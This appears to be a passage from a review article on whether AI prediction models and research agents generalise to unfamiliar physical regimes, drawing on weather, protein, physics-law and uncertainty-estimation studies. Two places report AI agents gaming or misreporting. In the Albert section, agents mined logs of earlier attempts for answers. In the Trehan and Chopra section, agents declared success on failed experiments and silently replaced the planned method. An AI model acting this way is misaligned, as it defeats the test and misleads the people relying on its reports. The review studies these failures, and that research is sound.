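*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, fluid flows and reacting chemicals. Each model takes five frames of a simulation and predicts the next ten. The test conditions form a grid of 25 regimes, which combine five levels of complexity in the starting pattern with five time gaps between frames. The models were trained on only three of these regimes: simple patterns with short gaps, medium patterns with medium gaps, and complex patterns with long gaps. The other 22 were either new combinations of familiar settings or settings outside the training range.

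The error depended strongly on which condition was outside the training range. The median error was 1.3 times the error in the familiar regimes when only the starting pattern was outside, and 1.9 times when only the time gap was. Waves were the worst case, at around nine times for most patterns.

For waves, the models were trained on frames two, three or four simulation steps apart, and the tests added frames one or five steps apart. The equation is the same at every gap, and a wave moves less between frames that are one step apart, which should make it easier to predict. The models' errors still rose about ninefold relative to familiar regimes. This suggests that they had learned how far waves usually travel between frames and did not properly work out the new pace from the five frames they were given.

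Chu and colleagues tried three remedies, the first of which was to shift the training data towards complex regimes while keeping the total amount fixed. The average relative error fell from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar regimes and from 0.436 to 0.424 for unfamiliar time gaps. However, the average ratio of error in unfamiliar cases to error in familiar ones rose from 4.33 to 4.98, and they concluded that richer data did not close the gap in error.

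That conclusion is right about the gap, but a user should look at the errors themselves as well as their ratio. The ratio can rise just because the model improved more on familiar cases, and someone who wants the smallest error would still choose the richer data. The average ratio also makes the damage look greater than it is. With evenly balanced training data, the average error for unfamiliar time gaps was 0.428, which is 1.9 times the average of 0.225 in familiar regimes. The individual ratios averaged 4.75 because a ratio becomes very large where the familiar error is tiny.

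The second remedy was pretraining. Among models of the same size, it increased the error in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and dynamics, and the average effect was slightly negative. It cut the error of an architecture called Poseidon by 38 per cent on a fluid flow that gradually dies down, but roughly tripled the error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population. The third remedy was a larger model. The largest version was the best in 23 of the 40 pairings, but in a quarter of comparisons a larger model did worse than the smallest one.

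### Weather models and unseen storms

Weather forecasting offers the best-controlled test of this kind on real data. AI weather models mostly learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, but forecasters need warnings of storms stronger than any in that record. Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but nobody has observed it.

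Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial gray swans by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

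The control did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Both forecast the cyclones fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The version that had never seen a strong cyclone produced forecasts that barely went below a pressure of 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the cyclone was already strong, this version predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in the training data. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm, but the hurricane reached Category 5.

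The usual scores would not have revealed the failure, because the version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, since the control had just as much data removed.

The model did generalise from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models still forecast that Category 5 cyclones in that ocean would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, the model did about as well as the one trained on all the data. It had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they did not help the model. Different physics drives them, and their winds relate differently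 to their pressure.

This distinction explains a forecast that at first looks like successful extrapolation. In April 2024, Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km across. The highest 12-hour total for the area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days earlier, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested how GraphCast could forecast a storm in Dubai heavier than those in its training data for the region. They fine-tuned the model on data that capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours, but left Dubai's own history unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai reached only slightly above 30 mm, even though the model still predicted the circulation correctly and its global accuracy barely changed. They conclude that GraphCast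 had learned from heavier storms in other places, a process they call translocation. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from lighter storms near Dubai.

The cyclone experiment is easier to interpret than the rainfall experiment because it only removes strong storms from the training data. Capping rainfall trains the model on data in which strong storms never bring more than 30 mm, which could also suppress any ability GraphCast might have to extrapolate. The researchers note that an unambiguous demonstration would require retraining the model from scratch, which was too expensive.

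Their paper also shows that models can miss extremes within their training range. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, but the model predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five later storms that brought more than 90 mm. A third model, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this to smoothing. Neural networks learn large-scale patterns more readily than fine detail, and heavy rain is concentrated in small areas. Fixing smoothing requires a different training method, rather than the different data needed when storms are missing from the training set.

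### Have newer weather models closed the gap?

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed the AI model Pangu-Weather on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A model can therefore fail on storms with unusual paths as well as on storms of unusual strength.

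Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that much of the discouraging evidence, including work by Zhang and colleagues on record-breaking weather, comes from models that produce a single forecast. They tested newer models that produce many possible forecasts. For 41 cyclones from 2025, a model called FGN predicted location better than the leading physics-based system about 90 per cent of the time. But it still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based system's estimates of them stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data.

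The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones trained it on a cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data, and have run it live since June 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its track forecasts have a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models, and that its intensity forecasts are better than those of specialised regional models such as HAFS. So AI models' weakness at forecasting intensity was due at least partly to their training data.

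These newer tests show that the models have become more useful for the kinds of storm that now occur, but none of the tests removed strong cyclones from the training data. It is therefore still unknown whether the models could forecast a cyclone stronger than any they were trained on. The FourCastNet experiment is the best evidence that they might not.

### Where does the drug bind?

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of the two together.

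In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models on altered versions of the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In one version, they replaced the amino acids lining the enzyme's binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The models largely continued to place ATP in or near its original site.

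The glycine result is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere even if it would not bind in reality. Placing ATP where phenylalanine has left no room for it is harder to explain this way.

A second test measures how accuracy changes with similarity to the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, assembled a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training data ended. Accuracy dropped as the structures became less like those in training. It was somewhat higher for ligands that the models had seen in many different proteins than for those they had seen in only one pocket. The benchmark also shows that a cut-off date makes a poor hold-out in this field, because laboratories keep publishing close relatives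 of structures they have already solved.

Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that its newer system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard benchmark of unfamiliar structures. This is a company's claim about its own closed system, but if it holds up, the drop in accuracy on such structures can be reduced.

### Does a useful predictor need the true law?

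A shortcut can still be useful, as Kepler's ellipses were to people who knew nothing of gravity. Vafa and colleagues took the Othello transformer that merged boards and fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, a task it had not been trained on. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training, so what it had learned about the game was useful, though incomplete.

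Failing the probe also shows only that a model doesn't extrapolate as one proposed mechanism would. Someone who described orbits by the shape and timing of their ellipses might understand orbits well but find a linear function of positions and velocities unnatural. Vafa and colleagues list the need to specify a mechanism in advance as a limitation of their method.

Sun and colleagues cite work by Hakim and Masanam, who gave AI weather models small local disturbances quite unlike any pattern in the training data. The models successfully predicted the atmosphere's response, which suggests that they had learned some of its dynamics. The disturbances weren't extreme, though, so this result is compatible with the failure on the strongest cyclones.

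How much a shortcut matters depends on how people use the model. A forecaster who needs cyclone tracks can use a model that can't predict how strong a cyclone can get. A shortcut is riskier for someone who adapts the model to new questions. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe scores generally did better on new questions about the board. It is riskier still for a scientist who reads the model as an explanation, since a model that predicted nearly perfect orbits implied nonsensical formulas for gravity.

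### Choosing a regime to hold out

Suppose a chemist has stability measurements for 40 families of enzymes between 20 and 60 °C, and wants predictions at 70 °C for a family that nobody has measured. She could train on 35 families up to 50 °C and test on the other five at 60 °C, which reproduces both the change of family and the 10 °C jump. A random hold-out would test neither. Testing each change separately would also help, because Chu and colleagues found that models can perform well under one kind of shift and fail under another.

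How many similar cases the test should remove from the training data depends on how many the model will have to learn from in actual use. Sun and colleagues distinguish a regional gray swan, such as the Dubai storm, from a global one, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data. If the chemist's training data already include other enzymes at 70 °C, her problem resembles the Dubai storm, and the test should leave comparable cases in. If no enzyme in her data has been measured above 60 °C, leaving in hot measurements from other families would make the test too easy. She should judge similarity by mechanism where she can, because FourCastNet learned nothing about the cyclones from storms outside the tropics, even though their pressures matched.

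A researcher should also check combinations of variables. During the Dubai storm, neither the wind nor the humidity was unprecedented for the area, but together they carried more moisture northwards than at any time in the training data for that area. Similarly, an enzyme may have been tested at a given temperature and at a given acidity, but never at both together.

A control model trained with the same amount of data removed at random shows whether a poor result comes from the missing regime or just from having less data. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. The score should measure what the researcher will rely on, since a good global average hid the missed cyclones. If she needs long forecasts, she has to test them directly, because across the physics models, the error on the first predicted frame had almost no correlation (0.04) with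 how fast errors grew over the next nine frames.

Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes on the held-out regime have in effect trained it on that regime, so the chemist should keep another regime untouched for the final test. Even then, her result applies only to changes like those she could imitate by splitting her data. If the new enzyme unfolds at 65 °C, she can't discover this by splitting data that stop at 60 °C, and a single measurement at 70 °C would be more informative than another hold-out.

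## Testing research agents on unfamiliar laws and contrary evidence

Unlike a prediction model, a research agent can request new measurements, so tests must examine which experiments it chooses and how it uses the results, as well as its final answer. Testers have concentrated on whether an agent can find a law that differs from those in the training data and whether it can give up a belief when evidence contradicts it. An agent that finds only familiar laws will apply them where they don't hold. If it also can't give up a belief, it won't correct the mistake even when measurements contradict the law.

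### Albert's invented worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, built an agent called Albert and ran it in five simulated worlds. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, loosely modelled the worlds on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, but gave each one about five rules that would be completely atypical on Earth. They keep the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the worlds are.

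Albert divides the work of a language model into roles. An explorer makes the first observations using three to six simulated instruments. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses and an experiment for each, a director picks one to test, and a technician runs it. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and no model found all five. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that capability rose significantly over six months but performance was uneven across fields. Models can evidently work out some rules that they can't have memorised, but a good result in one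 field is a poor predictor of results in another.

The scoring makes the agents look more dependable than they are. Each model had three runs per world, and only its best run counted. An agent that solves a world in 30 per cent of its runs would have about a 66 per cent chance of getting credit for it (1 − 0.7³), but a scientist who runs the agent once would have only a 30 per cent chance of getting a solution.

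The graders, language models with spot checks by humans, also took no points off for false rules. As Rowstron and Chadha point out, a model that finds three rules and invents two plausible ones can score the same as a model that finds three and claims no more. The scores therefore measure how much an agent can discover, but not whether it can distinguish real rules from invented ones, which matters most for awareness of failure.

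In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents tried to get the answers from records of previous attempts. The researchers regard this as sensible behaviour in a badly specified environment, and they prevented it by isolating each run. If they had not noticed, the score would have measured the retrieval of old results, much as the skin-cancer classifier's accuracy partly measured its ability to spot surgical ink.

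Albert also has an advantage over a working scientist. It is given fictitious instruments and asked for the rules of a strange world, so it has good reason to expect unfamiliar rules. A research agent analysing ordinary enzyme data gets no such hint when a familiar rule stops working.

### The alloy task

Rowstron and Chadha used a second task to find out which tools help an agent. Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best material. Each experiment returned noisy estimates of four properties, but the final score used the noiseless values, so a mixture could look excellent because of one lucky reading. Each experiment beyond the first 15 lowered the score. A good agent would repeat promising measurements and know when to stop.

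They tried four versions of Albert, with 50 runs for each model and version. One version had only the instruments, and the others added the ability to write and run code, a memory of strategies from earlier runs, or both. These additions alone helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. The Gemini models often wrote large optimisation programs that ran out of time or memory, while the GPT models mostly wrote small scripts to check candidates close to their best one.

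Dearnaley expected research systems to get much of their statistical rigour from programs that a neural network would use as tools. These agents had such tools but often used them badly, so testers need to check how well an agent uses its statistical tools as well as whether it can run them.

### Familiar physics with altered laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters real physical laws, so an agent's training can mislead it. The benchmark changes the exponents or operators in 12 known laws to make 108 altered ones. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance would then divide the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. Two measurements are enough to expose the change, provided that the agent takes them and accepts the results.

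Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent measures the law directly. In the harder ones, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent is given the system's other equations. A language model judges whether the submitted formula has the right structure, ignoring the values of constants. Its judgements matched those of human experts 98.3 per cent of the time.

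GPT-5 had the best overall score in the original study, at 75.9 per cent. Its score fell to 40.3 per cent on the hardest laws in the most complex systems, and even slight measurement noise sharply reduced accuracy. Access to a code interpreter helped weaker models but made some stronger ones worse. Zheng and colleagues found that these stronger models stopped exploring too early and used the interpreter to refine an incorrect formula.

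Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested three models in a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model | Correct laws, all tasks (%) | Correct laws, hardest tasks (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 40.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 12.5 | Yu and colleagues |
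| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 3.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 7.4 | Yu and colleagues |

The three newer models are small or fast ones, so the table doesn't show whether agents have become worse since GPT-5 or how well the current flagship models would do. It does show that a later release doesn't guarantee a higher score, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored below Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overall.

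The benchmark also measures how closely a submitted formula predicts the data, but this score can hide failures. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, checked 576 submissions from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Fourteen received a normal-looking error score even though they returned no prediction for some inputs where the true law gives an answer. One of these, a formula for the refraction of light, gave predictions for only 770 of 4,259 such inputs, and the score left out the rest. A formula that failed only at the edge of its range could therefore look accurate.

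Their main experiment tested one item on Dearnaley's checklist, the search for measurements on which rival hypotheses disagree. A program chose each measurement either at random or by one of two methods based on how far the model's candidate formulas disagreed. GPT-4.1 with a code interpreter recovered 11 of 24 laws with random choice and 10 with each disagreement method. Prediction errors were lower with the disagreement methods (about 0.12, compared with 0.21 for random choice).

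Discriminating experiments can still be useful. Random points spread over a wide range will often land where hypotheses disagree. For example, the parabola and its rival differ only beyond x = 1, so two thirds of random points between 0 and 3 would help separate them. Choosing points deliberately matters more when the informative region is small or measurements are expensive, and these simulated measurements were noise-free and easy to obtain.

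### Recognising the best candidate

An agent can find the right law and then submit a different one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from the research literature. In one version of each problem, they added new structure to a published formula and hid the modified formula in a simulator that the agent could query. GPT-6 scored 72 per cent for recovering the structure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.

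A submission that matched only the published formula earned half marks, so a model that reproduced every published formula and missed every addition would score 50. GPT-6's lead is therefore larger than it looks, and the other two models left much of the new structure undiscovered.

Huang and colleagues also scored the formulas that agents considered before submitting their answers. Weaker models proposed laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. They were worse at judging their own candidates, a skill close to what awareness of misgeneralisation requires.

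A better fit doesn't reliably show which law is more scientifically valid either. In a second version of the problems, agents worked with real data, and the researchers scored each law for its fit to held-out data and for whether it made scientific sense. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also the more valid one only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

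### Does the agent change its mind?

Suppose an agent thinks an unknown solution contains silver. It adds chloride, which would make silver precipitate as a white solid, but the solution stays clear. A chemist would reject the silver hypothesis, or at least check the test, but the agent might record "no precipitate" and go on treating the solution as if it contained silver.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this kind of behaviour in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some domains mostly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, for instance to identify metal ions in solution or work out the wiring of a hidden circuit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

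The researchers analysed traces, the written records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. In 68 per cent of them, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis but ran no experiment to test it. It revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26 per cent, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

There were too many traces for people to read closely, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a balanced sample. It marked each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and supported each label with a quotation. It then drew links between the steps, such as "tests" or "contradicts". Each pattern is a particular arrangement of steps and links in the resulting diagram. For example, evidence counts as ignored if no later step uses it. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with each other 92.6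 per cent of the time and with the model 95.7 per cent of the time.

That agreement is some evidence that the labels are reliable, although the check covered only 25 traces and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of other models. A more serious limit is that the labels describe what an agent wrote, and language models can leave out information they used or mention information that didn't affect what they did.

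The 68 per cent is a share of traces, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored 68 per cent of their evidence. The rate was highest, at 82 per cent, in procedural tasks, where an unused result, such as a message that a file has been converted, may be harmless. It was 60 per cent in tasks that required hypotheses, where unused evidence is more worrying.

The 26 per cent is even harder to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. If evidence contradicts the agent's hypothesis in 40 of 100 runs and the agent revises it in 26 of those, it has revised in 65 per cent of the runs where it needed to. If evidence contradicts the hypothesis in all 100 runs, the rate is 26 per cent. Testers can measure this rate by planting the contradiction. For instance, they can supply early data that favour a wrong rule and later data that refute it, then count the runs in which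 the agent abandons the rule.

The study provides strong evidence that these agents' written reasoning was often careless, and weaker evidence about how often they kept a belief they had reason to drop. All three models it tested are now old.

Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring the second problem, and they use a newer model. They counted runs in which the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but didn't revise its belief. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on *NewtonBench*, this happened in 15.7 per cent of 243 runs. In 25.1 per cent, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support. An agent that notes a failed prediction in its log may therefore still build on the hypothesis that failed.

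*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, three of which failed. The coding agent kept installing outdated versions of software that it apparently remembered from training, despite written instructions to find the latest ones. When something broke, it often blamed the newer version and went back to the old one. In another project, training was slow, so it replaced the planned method with a simpler one. The agents also declared success when the experiments had obviously failed. Four projects with models from 2025 can't establish how common such behaviour is, but they show that an agent can keep following an old habit despite both contrary instructions and contrary results.

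### Can a better scaffold fix it?

A scaffold is the program around a language model that gives it prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. If scaffolds could make agents use evidence properly, developers could improve existing systems without retraining the models. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt this would work. In their statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

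They also gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two correct steps were enough to improve results in procedural tasks, but agents identifying ions or molecules improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

However, the study compared only two scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. Neither made the model compare its hypotheses with its data. The 1.5 per cent figure shows that the choice between those two hardly mattered, but a scaffold that enforces better habits could still have a larger effect.

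Yu and colleagues built a scaffold called EpiCompass. After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis so far against all the data and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then redistributes its belief among the hypotheses. When the model tries to submit an answer, EpiCompass shows it the full record and lets it revise the answer or run more experiments. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failures to revise fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent of runs, and the share of correct laws rose from 46.6 to 60.9 per cent. This is a large gain for a change that doesn't alter the model, though most of the failures to revise remained. The share of correct laws also rose with the other two models, to 53.0 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 72.1 per cent for Muse Glimmer.

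A more elaborate scaffold had a bigger effect on open-ended research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the research questions of three machine-learning papers but withheld the findings. Their system, Station, runs several agents that choose their own directions and read each other's results. It recovered 62.7 per cent of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4 per cent with the same experiment time.

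Station achieves this partly by discouraging agents from changing direction. A supervising agent holds each one to its research plan for a fixed period, and Station regularly prompts the agents to consider whether their work is still worth pursuing. When the researchers removed both features, recovery on one task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. Persistence helps an agent that would otherwise drift to easier questions, but it could also keep an agent working on a wrong idea. Du and Chung measured how many findings the agents recovered, so their result doesn't show how readily the agents dropped wrong ideas.

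### Current agents on laboratory data

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested newer models on six research campaigns built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each campaign, an agent orders measurements of candidates over three or four rounds, with a budget that covers at most 11 per cent of them. The results come from recorded measurements in five campaigns and from a model of the experiment in the sixth. At the end, the agent submits a program that ranks candidates it could not measure.

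The agent must find enough good candidates among those it measures (the discovery gate) and accurately rank the unseen ones (the learning gate). Agents passed both gates in 51 of 180 trials. GPT-6 Astra passed both in 13 of its 18 trials (72 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 of 18 (67 per cent), a difference of one trial.

Of the 129 failures, 34 missed only the learning gate, 29 missed only the discovery gate, and 66 missed both. In the first 34, the agents found good candidates but couldn't predict which others would be good, so a successful search doesn't prove understanding.

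Two campaigns directly concern misgeneralisation. In a search for oxygen-producing catalysts, the final ranking covered a region that agents weren't allowed to measure, similar to the regime hold-outs for prediction models. Agents failed the learning gate in 17 of 30 trials. In a search for magnetic alloys, the good candidates lay in two separate regions, but the scientific literature pointed to only one. Agents failed 25 of 30 trials, and in nine they never reached the second region. Existing knowledge can therefore mislead even the best current agents.

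Unlike the trace study, these results cover recent models, but they record only outcomes, so they don't show whether an agent that never reached the second region ignored a clue or never saw one. The data are also public, so a model could have memorised some of the answers, although the researchers blocked access to known sources during the trials. The obvious next step is to label the traces of these trials as Ríos-García and colleagues did.

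### Proof checking in mathematics

A proof checker catches an agent's errors even when the agent doesn't notice them. The agent has to write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker rejects any invalid step, however confident the agent is and however little the problem resembles its training data.

The safeguard covers only what someone has formalised. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose still needs human referees, and an agent can write such proofs far faster than referees can read them.

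A formal proof can also establish the wrong thing. The checker confirms that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could prove that a difference is never negative, but the result would not hold for ordinary subtraction.

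Empirical science has no equivalent of the whole procedure. EpiCompass can check a hypothesis against every measurement so far, but two laws that fit them all will both pass. A proof checker could confirm that an enzyme's lifetime at 70 °C follows from a certain rate equation, but only a measurement can show whether the enzyme obeys that equation at 70 °C.

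## Estimating uncertainty and checking it under shift

If nobody has measured an enzyme at 70 °C, a chemist using a prediction for that temperature needs to know how far off it might be. Many research systems therefore attach an uncertainty estimate to each answer, such as "61 °C, give or take 2.5" or "90 per cent sure". The estimate is most useful when its size matches the actual errors, but it can still help if it is larger for less accurate predictions. A method that does well on both counts with familiar data can do badly after a distribution shift.

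### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how smooth the unknown function is. The user chooses a kernel, a formula k(x, x′) for how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. In most kernels this falls with the distance between the inputs. The measurements then determine a prediction at each new input x, with variance

v(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

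K contains the kernel's value for every pair of measured inputs, **k** contains its value for x paired with each measured input, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

Suppose a researcher has 20 slightly noisy measurements of y = x² between 0 and 1. She assumes that y typically lies within 1 of zero and that its values at inputs much more than 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated. At x = 3, the second term of the variance formula almost vanishes, and the process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the true value is 9. The process is correctly less certain far from its data, but the size of that uncertainty comes from her initial assumption. The measured values of y don't appear in the variance formula, so they affect the reported uncertainty only if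 she uses them to adjust the kernel.

Gaussian processes suit small data sets, where a scientist can often make a sensible assumption about smoothness. The computation needed for an exact answer grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so a million measurements take a billion times as much computation as a thousand. Approximations need less computation, but *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) found them hard to train on 37 million advertising records or on images in 1,000 classes. It also found that a Gaussian process used as the last layer of a neural network did no better than simpler last-layer methods.

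### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has a single value for each. The distribution starts as a prior and narrows as data arrive. To make a prediction, the network samples many sets of weights, computes an output with each set and averages the outputs. If the data leave a weight undetermined, its sampled values vary, and so do any outputs that depend on it.

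Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a large network, so developers approximate it. One method, Bayes-by-Backprop, fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the exact one. Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing network. It repeats each prediction, switching off a new random set of neurons each time, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. It needs only one training run, but each answer requires dozens or hundreds of passes through the network.

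The approximations can be unreliable. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 15 laboratory tests from the drug company AstraZeneca. Bayes-by-Backprop ranked compounds best on several tests, including one for how fast liver cells break a compound down. But on one test of drug activity, it scored inactive compounds above active ones more often than not, while a plain network ranked them well. The researchers didn't tune the width of Bayes-by-Backprop's prior, which might have helped.

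### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. If each network predicts both a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ², the variance of the combined prediction from M networks is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the average noise that the networks predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures their disagreement and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

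Suppose five networks predict that an enzyme melts at 58, 60, 61, 62 and 64 °C, and each expects measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The mean prediction is 61 °C. The average noise variance is 2.25, and the variance from disagreement between the networks is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4. The total variance is 6.25, so the ensemble predicts 61 °C with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. Since most of the variance comes from disagreement, the chemist would probably learn more from measuring similar enzymes than from repeating her measurements with a better instrument.

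Ensembles are simple to build, and their networks can be trained in parallel. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes them as a strong practical baseline for molecules. Their drawback is the compute needed to train every network. Friesacher and colleagues trained 25 for each ensemble, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit.

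### Why members can agree and still be wrong

Disagreement measures only how much the members' predictions differ. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 points from the parabola between 0 and 1. She resamples them with replacement, fits a straight line to each resample, and treats the lines as an ensemble. At x = 3, their predictions cluster around 2.83 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. She also estimates each line's noise level from its errors on the training data, which gives about 0.075. The formula combines these into a standard deviation of 0.08, but the actual error is 6.17.

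Adding more lines would not help, because they all share the assumption that causes the error. Neural networks are more flexible, so their predictions may differ from one another beyond the data, but they can also share a mistake, as the skin-cancer classifiers did when they relied on surgical ink.

### Confidence from language models

The easiest way to get an uncertainty estimate from a research agent is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. This takes one extra question, works without access to the model's weights, and can cover a whole project as easily as a single fact. Kadavath and colleagues provided some early evidence for this approach in 2022, showing that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. However, the stated number is generated text and need not match the model's success rate.

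Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum is over all groups.

Suppose a chemist asks a language model ten times how a mutation affects an enzyme. Seven answers mean "more stable", two mean "less stable" and one means "no effect". The semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, however differently they were worded. If all ten were worded differently and she counted each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits in both cases.

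Semantic entropy requires several full answers and a way to judge which ones match. Generating those answers takes little compute for a short factual question but a lot for an agent that must run hours of experiments for each one. The method also has the same weakness as the ensemble of lines. All the samples come from one model, so if that model has learned a wrong rule, it may give the same wrong answer in every sample.

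### Checking calibration

Calibration requires cases with known answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

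(100/200) × 0.20 + (100/200) × 0 = 0.10

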